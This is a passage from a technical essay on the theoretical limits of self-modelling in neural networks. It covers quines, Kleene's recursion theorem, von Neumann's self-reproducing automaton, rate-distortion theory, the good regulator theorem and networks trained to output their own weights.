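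For a single forward pass, a similar conclusion follows without the flawed step. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so no two layers can each read the other's output for the same token. No attention head or other layer reads the output of the neurons in the last MLP layer, so it affects the next forward pass only through the output token. Earlier layers may still predict what those neurons will do, but without reading their output.

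### Running a model inside a model

A network could also try to learn about itself by simulation, using some of its layers to run a copy of itself and the rest to act on the result. Transformers can run smaller transformers. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) designed a network with fewer than 2 billion weights that simulates a language model with 125 million. Within one forward pass, the larger network runs the smaller model on part of a text, approximately computes how to improve the smaller model's weights, and then runs the improved version on the rest of the text. Panigrahi and colleagues estimated that earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights to simulate a far simpler model.

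The outer network was about 16 times the size of the inner one. Its attention heads could read the inner model's weights from extra vectors placed before the text, so it didn't have to find them by examining its own weights. The outer network's own weights couldn't hold the inner model's because they stay fixed during a forward pass, and the simulation had to change the inner model's weights.

Later constructions show how much depth and width simulation requires. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a network that takes the weights of any single attention layer and some data as input, and computes that layer's output. The network needs three layers just to multiply two matrices, and one attention layer involves several such multiplications. A network that simulated itself this way would run out of layers long before finishing.

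Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, avoid the extra layers by using more width. They describe a transformer with fixed weights that can imitate any transformer in a given class, with the same number of layers and heads, if the input embedding encodes the target's weights. For a target with $L$ layers, input width $d_{\text{in}}$ and one head of dimension $d$ per layer, the simulator needs a width of

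$$(L+1)\max(2d,\, d_{\text{in}}).$$

The simulator is always wider than the network it simulates. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, the required width grows as $H^L$, because the simulator keeps a separate block of numbers for every path through the heads. In one experiment with two heads per layer and three layers, the simulator had a width of 1,024, while a standard transformer with the same heads would have a width of 56. For 32 heads per layer and 32 layers, $H^L$ is about $10^{48}$.

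Liu and colleagues prove that simulators reproducing the target's attention patterns must grow exponentially, but simulators that use other methods might grow more slowly. Their exact result also does not cover the learned normalisation layers common in language models. Still, their construction cannot simulate itself, because it is wider than any network it can imitate. It also finishes the simulation only at its last layer, so no layers remain to act on the result.

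*Diagonalizing Through the $\omega$-Chain* (Sung, 2026) makes a similar argument about time. To decide whether an arbitrary program stops within $T$ steps, a machine must simulate it for up to $T$ steps and then use at least one more to output the answer. The proof assumes that step-by-step simulation is the only method, which is more plausible for a method that must work on every program than for one designed for a single program. Sung extends the result to fixed-depth circuits in a remark, without proof.

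If a 32-layer network needs all its layers, layer 10 cannot contain the exact final output for every input in a form that layer 11 could read. Otherwise, a simple readout could replace layers 11 to 32. Layer 10 may still predict the output exactly for some inputs, or predict one property of the output for nearly all inputs.

Part of a network can predict the result of later layers without simulating them if their computation has a shortcut. Consider a counter with seven positions arranged in a circle. Its position after 25 moves depends only on the sum of the moves, so a network can compute the sum and skip the 24 intermediate positions. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to simulate simple state machines for 15 to 25 steps. The transformers failed when trained directly on the final answer, but succeeded when they first learned to write out the intermediate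 states, which training then gradually removed.

Even one-layer transformers could learn this in some cases, so they cannot have used a separate layer for each step. Experiments that varied width and depth at a roughly fixed number of weights suggest that the networks spread the intermediate work across their width. A network might learn a similar shortcut for predicting some property of what its later layers will compute, such as whether its answer will be a refusal. Whether such a shortcut exists depends on how regular the later computation is, not on the network's size.

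## Programs that contain their own full description: quines and the recursion theorem

Some programs contain a complete description of themselves. The simplest are quines, which print their full source code without reading it from a file and can be only a few dozen characters long. They are the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that no part of a system can describe the whole.

### A two-line program that prints itself

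This Python program is a quine:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template starts with `s = `, a placeholder, `%r`, and a line break, which Python writes as `\n`. The rest is the program's second line, with the percent sign doubled because a single one would start another placeholder.

The second line fills in the template and prints the result. In Python, `s % s` uses `s` both as the template and as the text that goes into its placeholder. The placeholder `%r` inserts the text as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with the line break written as `\n`. Python therefore prints `s = `, the quoted template, a line break and `print(s % s)`, which together make up the original program.

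Python uses the same text in two ways. To the left of the percent sign, the text is a template for what to print, and to the right it is data that Python copies without interpreting. The program avoids the regress of Royce's map because the template contains only a mark showing where its copy goes, not the copy itself. The template has 20 characters, half as many as the program it describes.

A program can also use its description without printing it. If we change `s % s` to `len(s % s)` in the second line, and make the matching change in the template, the new program prints 50, its own length. By the recovery standard, it has a complete self-model of its code, and it uses that self-model to compute its length.

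The change added five characters to the second line and five to the template. Zhang and colleagues consider this doubling inherent in self-referential systems, because each new function has to appear both in the working part and in the description. But a program can avoid it by running its own description as code:

```python
exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')
```

This program is also a quine, and adding `len` to it takes only five characters. The doubling comes from one common design, so a system with a complete self-description does not have to be twice as large as one without.

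### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

John von Neumann found the same structure in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. He imagined machines floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, his self-reproducing machine has a constructor $A$, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier $B$, which duplicates any blueprint, and a controller $C$. It also carries a blueprint of these three components, written $\phi(A+B+C)$. It reproduces in three steps:

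1. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint.
2. The constructor follows one copy and builds a new $A+B+C$ from loose parts.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. It doesn't have to, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it. The constructor uses the blueprint as instructions and the copier uses it as data. The Python quine uses its template in the same two ways.

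The machine can also carry extra equipment $D$. If the blueprint includes $D$, every descendant inherits it. Descendants also inherit random changes to that part of the blueprint, so these machines can evolve. But damage to the plans for $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann concluded that such machines can build only machines simpler than themselves if they are below a critical size, but can build machines at least as complex as themselves if they are above it. He never defined complexity precisely, but he connected the critical size with the ability to reproduce.

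### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that self-description is available to every program. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that the program with source code $e$ computes. (If the program runs forever on some input, $\varphi_e$ has no value there.) Let $f$ be any procedure that turns source code into other source code and always finishes. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that some code $e$ satisfies

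$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

The program $e$ therefore behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

For the proof, take any code $u$ and let $d(u)$ be the code of the following program: "On input $x$, run $u$ on its own code, treat the result as source code, and run that on $x$." Writing this program down always takes finite time, even if running it would take forever. By definition,

$$\varphi_{d(u)} = \varphi_{\varphi_u(u)}.$$

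Computing $d$ and then applying $f$ is also something a program can do. Let $v$ be the code of that program, so that $\varphi_v(u) = f(d(u))$, and set $e = d(v)$. Then

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} = \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}.$$

Running $u$ on its own code is the same diagonal step used to construct a behaviour missing from every table of self-models. Here it produces a fixed point because the list of all programs already includes every transformation a program can carry out. This is a direct application of Lawvere's theorem, rather than of its contrapositive.

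The theorem applies even when $f$ changes a program to output 1 instead of 0 and 0 instead of 1. There is still a program that behaves the same as its changed version, but it runs forever, because any answer it gave would differ from the changed version's answer.

To give a program its own code, let $g(y, x)$ be anything a program can compute from a code $y$ and an input $x$. Let $f(y)$ be the code of a program that takes $x$ and computes $g(y,x)$. The theorem then provides a code $e$ with

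$$\varphi_e(x) = g(e, x).$$

So a programmer can implement the line "let $c$ be my own source code" at the start of any program. If $g$ just returns $y$, the result is a quine.

### A program that simulates itself

Let $g(y,x)$ run the code $y$ on the input $x$ for at most $T$ steps and report what happened. The recursion theorem gives a program that does this with its own code. Zhang and colleagues, following Cutland, call it the introspection program.

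The construction works even without the limit $T$. They say the limit is necessary because the theorem requires a procedure that always finishes, but that procedure only has to write the simulating program, and writing always finishes. Without the limit, though, the resulting program never reports anything, because it simulates a copy that simulates a further copy, and so on.

With the limit, the simulation always lags behind the run. Suppose the program takes 1,000 steps to reconstruct its code and then 10 steps to simulate each of its own steps. After 11,000 steps, it has simulated the first 1,000, so the simulated copy has just finished reconstructing its own code. After 111,000 steps, the copy has reached step 11,000, and the copy inside that one has reached step 1,000. The nesting gets deeper over time but is finite at every step.

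The lag also protects such a program from the diagonal argument. Consider a program that simulates itself for 10,000 steps, reverses the simulated answer if there is one, and otherwise answers yes. This program doesn't contradict itself, because simulating 10,000 steps takes more than 10,000 steps. The simulated copy has not yet answered when the simulation ends, so the program answers yes. Its self-model is accurate for the first 10,000 steps but doesn't cover the later step at which the program answers.

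A program may still learn something useful by simulating itself on another input, since that run may be shorter than the current one. For example, it could check whether its sorting routine handles an empty list.

### Why the counting argument survives

The counting argument applies to a self-model that must distinguish many possible states. A quine describes only one program, and the programmer wrote that description in advance. If someone adds a space to the second line, making it `print(s  % s)`, the program still prints the old version with a single space. Its description of itself is now false, and nothing in the program can detect the error. The altered row in Llama's token table is the same kind of case.

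A quine also leaves out most of what is involved in running it. Its code stays the same throughout the run, but the contents of memory change with every step, including the steps that build the description. When Python evaluates `s % s`, its memory holds the 20-character template, the 40-character result and several megabytes of the interpreter, but the quine doesn't describe this running state.

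Writing out the full description also takes extra space. The template contains half of the program's characters, and the rest appear only when the computer unpacks it into new memory or onto a screen. Von Neumann's machine likewise needs loose parts from the container. The careful version of the impossibility argument still holds, but the careless version, that no part of a system could ever describe the whole, is wrong. A small part can hold a complete description of something fixed if there is time and spare memory to unpack it.

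### Which neural networks have spare memory

A recurrent neural network feeds its activations back into itself at every step. It can run any program if its numbers have unlimited precision, because a single number can then serve as an expandable memory. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the classical construction, which stores a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, in one hidden unit. Two stacks are enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

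One such encoding uses base-4 digits, with 1 standing for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1. To add a bit, the unit divides its value by four and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove the latest bit, it multiplies by four and subtracts 1 or 3. A stack of 1,000 bits therefore needs a number with 2,000 binary digits. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) proves that just $m + 2n + 1$ neurons of unbounded precision can simulate a Turing machine with $m$ symbols and $n$ states. (Here $m$ is not the width.) In bfloat16, by contrast, one unit could hold a stack of only about four bits before rounding destroyed the oldest.

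Realpe-Gómez (2018) pointed out in *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* that a recurrent network could "in principle" output its own description, because recurrent networks with rational weights are as powerful as Turing machines. His paper is about quantum theory and he did not build such a network, but the argument is easy to fill in. Let $C$ be the procedure that converts a program into the parameters of a network that runs it. By the recursion theorem, some program $e$ prints $C(e)$. The network with parameters $C(e)$ runs $e$, so it prints its own parameters.

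Realpe-Gómez also suggests that a self-referring nervous system must consist of two parts that describe each other, and that this might explain why the brain has two hemispheres. This seems unlikely to follow from the theorem, which doesn't require two physical halves. The two parts of a quine are two uses of a text, and the `exec` program fits both into a single expression.

A transformer's forward pass stores its activations in a fixed number of bits and stops after the last layer. When the transformer generates text, however, it can use that text as external memory, which is how the idealised transformer of Schnabel and colleagues can solve any decidable problem. With this memory, a transformer could output its own parameters one token at a time if its weights somehow encoded them.

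An ordinary trained network would have difficulty storing all its own weights. At the memorisation rate of 3.6 bits per weight, it can store less than a quarter of the 16 bits in each weight. To reproduce them all from memory, it would need weights regular enough to compress by a factor of more than four. Researchers have trained small networks to output their own weights, a line of work that *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) traces to the Neural Network Quine of 2018.

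### A model with access to its weight file

A language model with software tools doesn't have to store a description of its weights if it can open the file that contains them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this file is about 16 gigabytes. The model could read it in pieces and write notes, or run code that searches the file, measures any matrix in it, or starts a second copy of the model and records its activations.

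This would remove some of the limits that apply to a forward pass. For example, the model could compute a 256-bit checksum of the file and compare it with an earlier one to detect a change, even in a row of the token table that its prompt never uses. The checksum is far too short to reconstruct the weights from, but an accidental change to the file would almost certainly alter it.

The file describes the weights completely, but the model can use only a small part of it in any one forward pass. Anything the model concludes from the rest has to reach that pass as notes or measurements, which are also selective and lossy. Reading the file doesn't give the model privileged access to itself either, because an outside researcher with the same file could learn the same things.

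### How many outputs a prompt can select

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what prompts can do, which bears on whether a short prompt could make a transformer recite its weights without reading them from a file. The paper calls a sequence of tokens accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always chooses the most probable next token. The prompts may consist of arbitrary vectors, not just the vectors of real tokens, which makes the model more flexible than it is in ordinary use.

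Suppose a prompt has $p$ vectors of width $m$, each coordinate lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model cannot distinguish values within the same interval of length $\varepsilon$. The packing argument that limited a single residual vector then limits the whole prompt. The model can distinguish at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{mp}$$

prompts. Each one leads to a single output, so there are no more accessible sequences than that. But there are $V^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens, so once $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $p$, most sequences are inaccessible. Beyond the threshold, each additional token divides the bound on the accessible share by $V$. Random sampling doesn't help much, since a model can never produce an inaccessible sequence with a probability above 50%.

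Meyer and colleagues tested this with the method of Kuratov and colleagues, optimising one to five prompt vectors to reproduce chosen strings. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, success stayed high up to a certain string length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, and it was greater for passages from books than for random strings. The simplest version of the bound was 8 to 20 times the measured limit, depending on the model. A refined version, which allowed for the shape of the space the embeddings occupy and for some tokens being easier to reach than others, was 5 to 11 times the measured limit.

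The weight file of Llama 3.1 8B holds about two million times as many bits as one prompt vector, so selecting an arbitrary file of that size would take about two million prompt vectors, far more than the 128,000 positions in the context window. Prompts made of ordinary text can select even fewer outputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, about 128,000 for this model, there are only $V^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens, so they can produce at most one in 128,000 of the possible 101-token strings.

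These bounds rule out a fixed model that could recite any weight file requested in a short prompt. They hold for most long strings but not necessarily for any particular one, so a model might still be able to recite its own weights, just as a quine prints its own source code. To do so, it would need a description of those weights built in.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that a transformer can produce only finitely many sequences, however long its prompt. This requires the stronger assumption that the model can distinguish only finitely many overall distributions of prompt vectors. Even then, with a width of 4,096 and $2r/\varepsilon = 15$, the threshold length is more than $10^{4900}$ tokens, while the weight file of Llama 3.1 8B would take fewer than $10^{10}$.

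They illustrate this limit with models that they trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and that failed abruptly on longer strings. A limit of that size can't explain the failures. The models probably did not learn a copying method that worked on strings longer than those they were trained on.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's critical size by analogy to self-improving AI systems. They propose an "introspection threshold", a level of self-modelling below which self-improvement stalls or degrades, and above which each version of a system can produce a better one. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults.

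The construction adds two components to the self-simulating program. An evaluator $V$ evaluates the record of the simulated steps, and a modifier $M$ uses the result to write new source code. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can apply this whole procedure to itself. Running the new code starts the next round.

Such a program provably exists. They also prove that no evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible new version, whether that version meets a given standard of performance. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial property of the functions that arbitrary programs compute. Their evaluator avoids the problem by judging only what happens within $T$ steps.

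Two of their other theorems are weaker than they look. The first states that a program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a series of self-modifications. The proof uses a modifier that counts through all strings until the target appears, and then a different modifier that outputs the target. But by their definition, a program uses the evaluator and modifier it already contains, so it has only one possible successor. For example, a program whose modifier returns its code unchanged never becomes anything else. The theorem holds only if someone may choose the modifiers to suit the target, and even then it doesn't show that the modifications improve the program.

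The second states that any finite, self-contained program that can make every chosen edit to itself must consist of a body and a separate description of that body. The proof correctly shows that such a program can print its own source, but the two-part layout doesn't follow from this, because the `exec` quine prints its source while storing its working code only once.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a conjecture and that their formal results do not guarantee that any real system's performance would keep rising. Their analogy also has a gap, because they class blind mutation with von Neumann's degenerative machines, even though the self-reproducing machines above his critical size evolve through such mutation. Self-simulation may be a good way to improve a system, but not a necessary one.

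Their case that current models lack complete self-access depends on what counts as the system. For a model alone, the description would have to cover the weights, which the model cannot read. An agent built around a model also has ordinary program code, which some agents can rewrite. They cite the Gödel Agent, which edits the code that directs its model but leaves the model unchanged. They add that a forward pass has too few steps for open-ended self-simulation, and that written reasoning adds steps but works on text rather than the weights.

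I think they are right about models as engineers usually deploy them. But the lack of access is a design choice, which anyone can reverse by giving the model its weight file. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a system would not need an internal self-description, but reply that it would not be autonomous because it would depend on outside support. That reply makes the threshold matter less in practice, since a program that reads its source from a disk can edit itself as well as a quine can.

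### Whether weights allow exact self-reference

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network can refer to its own weights only approximately. They reason that weights are numerical, not symbolic, so small errors would build up each time the network represented itself.

But a stored weight is a symbol, which in bfloat16 is one of 65,536 patterns of 16 bits. A weight file is a finite string of such patterns, which a computer can copy without error. A network could output a weight exactly by producing each of its 16 bits as a separate yes-or-no answer.

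A network that outputs only an approximate value for a weight can still recover the exact weight by rounding. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, so if the output is within 1/256 of the true weight, rounding to the nearest value gives that weight. The next copy then starts with no error. If the outputs are less accurate than this, or are not rounded, errors build up from one copy to the next.

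Their claim is therefore better as a prediction about training than as a limit on what networks can represent. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps and usually leaves some error in every output, so a network that learns to describe its weights may never become accurate enough for rounding to work.

Rounding does make a network's behaviour harder to predict. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two machines running identical weights may add in different orders, compute slightly different activations, and occasionally choose different tokens. To predict a network's exact output in every case, a self-model would have to specify the order of the arithmetic as well as the weights.

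## The theory of lossy self-models: what a limited summary should keep

Unlike the fixed code of a quine, a network's running state changes with every token, so a self-model of that state usually has to leave most of it out. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory is the standard tool for deciding what to keep. The method is to fix the number of bits available, assign a penalty to each possible error, and look for the encoding with the lowest expected penalty.

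### Three bits for four quantities

Suppose four independent quantities, A to D, describe a network's state. Each has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, their variances are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the cost of an error is its square. With no bits, the best guess for each quantity is its average, and the expected cost is the sum of the variances, 21.25. Spending $r$ bits on a quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ lowers its cost to

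$$D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2r},$$

so each bit divides the cost by four.

With three bits available, the first should go to A, where it lowers the loss from 16 to 4. A and B then both have a loss of 4, so each gets one of the two remaining bits. The best code therefore uses two bits for A, one for B and none for C or D. The remaining loss is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25, about 15% of the original. Dividing the bits equally among the four quantities would leave a loss of 7.5.

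The formula implies that a small increase in $r$ lowers a quantity's loss in proportion to the loss that remains. The best code therefore brings every quantity it describes down to the same remaining loss and ignores any quantity that starts below that level. Engineers call this reverse water-filling. Here, D gets no bits until the budget exceeds six bits. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) describes the same effect in signal processing, where a code with few bits sends no information about the weakest components. If the quantities are correlated, one first rotates the axes to get independent quantities, as *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) explains.

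Shannon's formula assumes a code that encodes many readings together. A network that encodes each state separately does somewhat worse, because the best one-bit code for a single Gaussian value leaves 36% of the variance instead of 25%. With a separate code for each quantity, the same split gives a loss of about 4.6, which is still the lowest of any way to divide three whole bits.

### Weighting errors by usefulness

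Variance measures how much a quantity changes, but errors about a quantity that changes a lot may do little harm. Suppose A is the overall activity of a layer, and D is a faint signal that separates remembered answers from guesses. If D matters far more to what the network does next, errors in estimating D should count for more than errors in estimating A.

If D has a weight of 256, an error in D counts as much as an error 16 times as large in A. A quantity with weight $w$ contributes $w\sigma^2 2^{-2r}$ to the total weighted squared error, so the best way to allocate bits is to treat its variance as $w\sigma^2$.

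| Quantity | Variance | Bits with equal weights | Weight | Weight × variance | Bits with these weights | Weighted cost left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 256 | 64 | 2 | 4 |

D has the lowest variance and got no bits under the earlier code, but now it gets two of the three. The weighted error is 13. Under the earlier code it would be 67, nearly all of it from D.

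The useful fact often lies outside the network's state. For example, a network may need to predict whether its answer will turn out to be right, and its activations are only evidence about that. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) studies codes for such hidden facts. In the Gaussian case, if suitable axes exist, the best code is again a weighted form of water-filling.

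Experiments on language models show why the weights matter. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared activations under pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the model should answer at once or take its time. They tested six such contrasts, and a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the average differences. They interpret this direction as a general sign that the prompt had changed. A code that kept only the highest-variance direction might therefore record that the prompt had changed but not how. Whether models can report high-variance directions more easily than others is a separate question that experiments can test.

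### Summaries that are worth their bits

Under this theory, a summary should keep facts that take few bits to store and often change what the network should do. For a language model, confidence is an obvious candidate. Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and it gets 70% of questions right. If it always answers, it averages 0.1 points per question. Suppose a one-bit monitor then flags two-thirds of the questions, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 20% of the rest. If it answers only the flagged questions, its average rises to 0.57. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models assess their own thinking, gives the example of a medical system that says "I don't know" when key patient information is missing and refers the case to a clinician.

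A network needs only one bit per name to record whether it has learned anything about a person or place. It can store this bit in the residual stream at the name's last token and use it for any later question about that name. It can also compute the bit before it starts to answer, early enough to look the name up instead.

Naming the current task takes about 10 bits if there are a thousand possible tasks, and the task usually stays the same for hundreds of tokens. Many layers need this information anyway. It also prevents mistakes such as obeying an instruction in a document the model is supposed to translate, since a model that represents itself as translating has a reason to translate the instruction instead.

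An attention schema is a simplified description that a system keeps of its own attention. A full record would be much larger. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and identifying one token in a full context takes 17 bits, so recording even just the token that each head attends to most would take about 17,400 bits. Recording which of eight documents the network mostly attends to takes only three bits, and could be enough for the network to detect that it is using the wrong one.

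General dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, hardly vary between inputs, so a network can store them once in its weights. They take up no room in the residual stream until the network uses them. Knowing one disposition can help a model predict its responses to thousands of prompts. A model planning a long task, for instance, could use it to anticipate which steps it will refuse.

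A log of individual neurons has neither advantage. Suppose all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were independent, Gaussian and equally important. Using 1,000 bits to record them would reduce the total error by only 0.3%, because each neuron would get about 0.002 bits. Most entries would be useless even if storage were unlimited, since knowing that neuron 9,000 in layer 12 was active rarely changes what the network should do. A neuron that reliably indicated a coming mistake would be worth recording, but so would any other good indicator of mistakes.

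Li and colleagues found some evidence that a residual stream can contain summaries of this kind. In two larger Qwen3 models, linear probes identified all six contrasts almost perfectly. Adding the "effort" direction to the activations of the 30-billion-weight model shortened its answers by 28% and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 81% to 88%. The direction for the audience's expertise was easy to detect but had almost no effect when added, so a summary can be present without being useful.

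But Li and colleagues created these states through the wording of the prompts. A probe for "self-assessed capability" had to separate prompts that called the model an expert from prompts that called it a small model that often makes mistakes, so the probe may only have detected what the prompt said. A probe could perfectly read the effort contrast after the first layer of the 30-billion-weight model, which fits that explanation. The six directions were also nearly at right angles, but this is usual for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

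### The good regulator theorem

A designer can use rate-distortion theory to decide what a self-model should keep, but the theory doesn't show that a network needs one. To argue that networks do need one, people often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control, in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator observes the state $S$ of a system and takes an action $R$. The state and the action together determine an outcome, $Z = \psi(R,S)$. They count regulation as successful if the entropy of $Z$, a measure of its unpredictability, is as low as possible.

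Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. If $z_1$ is at least as common overall as $z_2$, always taking the action that leads to $z_1$ in that state makes the common outcome more common and lowers the entropy. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. It may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but it doesn't need to, and without that randomness its action is a function of the state.

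*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that chooses its action by coin toss in one state gets outcome $z_1$ five times in six and $z_3$ otherwise, so the outcome's entropy is 0.65 bits. Replacing the coin toss with the right action gives $z_1$ every time, which reduces the entropy to zero.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. They call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system, but it may be constant. If one action leads to the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes that action is optimal, and its action carries no information about the state. The outcome may also be bad, because the theorem judges a regulator only by how low it keeps the entropy of outcomes, and a thermostat that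 reliably heats a room to 350°F keeps it very low.

Many later papers read more into the theorem than it proves. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the claim that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rightly rejects using the theorem to argue for machine consciousness, but still accepts that it makes internal models necessary for regulation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more cautious and considers the premises very unlikely to hold in the real world.

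The theorem gives even less support to self-models. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a layer that responds in a fixed way to the network's own state would count as a model of that state, although responding to a state is not the same as representing it. Good control may also need very little information. For example, normalisation layers in transformers rescale each residual vector to a standard size, and they need only the vector's length to do this.

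### When limited memory requires a model

John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds conditions that do force a regulator to store something worth calling a model. The regulator receives information, keeps a summary $M$ of it, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. It has to decide optimally while storing as little as possible.

Suppose a network estimates that its answer has a 60% chance of being right in one case and a 90% chance in another, and later learns how harmful a mistake would be. If answering is always worthwhile above 50%, $M$ need not distinguish the two cases. It must distinguish them if a more harmful mistake might raise that threshold to 75%, and if every threshold is possible, it must distinguish every probability. Wentworth proves more generally that, with a rich enough range of later decisions, the smallest optimal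 summary contains exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the earlier information.

This is the best theoretical case for a confidence signal in a network, because a residual stream is a narrow channel and later tokens often change the stakes. But the summary has to be larger when it must support a wider range of decisions. If the channel is too narrow to support optimal decisions, Wentworth's result no longer applies, and the summary has to trade some errors for others, as in the four-quantity example.

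*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original entropy result to regulators that see only part of the system. It emphasises that the result concerns a regulator's behaviour and does not reveal its internal structure; a lookup table with the right outputs would also satisfy it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They start with a set of acceptable pairs of agent and environment states, which the agent and environment never leave. In each agent state, the observer attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state. These beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives input. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one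 unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial. The model in their theorem is of the environment, even when a system regulates its own internal state, so a self-model follows only if we treat one part of a network as the agent and the rest as its environment.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures success by how much a regulator shortens the shortest description of the system's output. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits saved, and let $M(W{:}R)$ be the number of bits that knowing the regulator $R$ saves in describing the world $W$. Given the output $x$, and with shorter programs more probable in advance, he proves that

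$$\Pr(W,R \mid x) \le C\, 2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}$$

for some constant $C$. A particular pair that shares 20 bits fewer than $\Delta$ therefore has a bound about a million times lower than one that shares $\Delta$ bits.

Ruffini's bound does not support the conclusion that a successful regulator is exponentially unlikely to share little information with its world, because the bound applies to each pair of regulator and world separately, and there may be a great many pairs. For example, a world might print a random 100-bit string unless it receives a signal, in which case it prints only zeros. A regulator that always sends the signal succeeds in every such world but contains no information about the string. There are $2^{100}$ such worlds, so each is extremely improbable, but their combined probability does not shrink as the string gets longer.

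### What training would have to reward

These results describe optimal codes and regulators, but gradient descent may not find them. What a network learns can depend on how training penalises errors, as in the toy networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. Rate-distortion theory also does not account for the computation needed to produce a summary. A confidence signal may take only three bits to store but many layers to compute, and the network might perform better if it used those layers to work out the answer.

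Training on next-token prediction may not reward a self-model. The training text comes from other writers, and what they wrote next does not depend on the network's activations. Without added randomness, the preceding text and the weights determine those activations, so knowing them adds no information about the next token beyond what the text provides. For an ideal predictor with unlimited computation, every fact about its own processing would have a weight of zero, and the best code would give it no bits.

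A real network has limited computation, so a fact about its own processing can be a useful shortcut. For example, if it fails to recall a date, a signal of that failure can help it spread probability over several dates instead of concentrating it on one. But this may require only uncertainty about the date, without the network representing that uncertainty as its own.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights based on the results of the model's own outputs. If wrong answers score lower than "I don't know", the model gains directly from predicting whether it will be right. It gains nothing from this prediction if both score zero, because guessing then never lowers its score.

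## Experiments with neural networks that output their own weights

Ordinary training may do little to reward a network for describing itself, but researchers can do so directly, most literally by training the network to output its own weights.

A network can't have one output for each of its weights, because each output needs weights of its own. With 100 units in the last hidden layer, every new output adds 100 weights, so the network always has more weights than outputs.

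### Asking for one weight at a time

*Neural Network Quine*, by Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson, gets round this by having the network output one weight at a time. The input is the address of a weight, and the single output should be that weight's value. The address is a list of 20,100 numbers, one for each trainable weight, with a 1 at the requested weight's position and 0 everywhere else. The list is longer than a plain number such as 7,301, but it avoids a problem with plain numbers, which is that a network's output can change only by a limited amount between the inputs 7,301 and 7,302, and the two weights may be very different.

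Such a long input causes the same problem at the other end of the network, because connecting it to 100 hidden units takes 2.01 million weights. Chang and Lipson set these weights at random, never trained them, and excluded them from the weights the network had to reproduce. In effect, each trainable weight gets a fixed random label of 100 numbers. The trainable part has 20,100 weights, which matches two 100 × 100 matrices plus 100 weights leading to the output. Anyone rebuilding the network from its outputs would also need the 2.01 million random numbers, or the seed that generated them.

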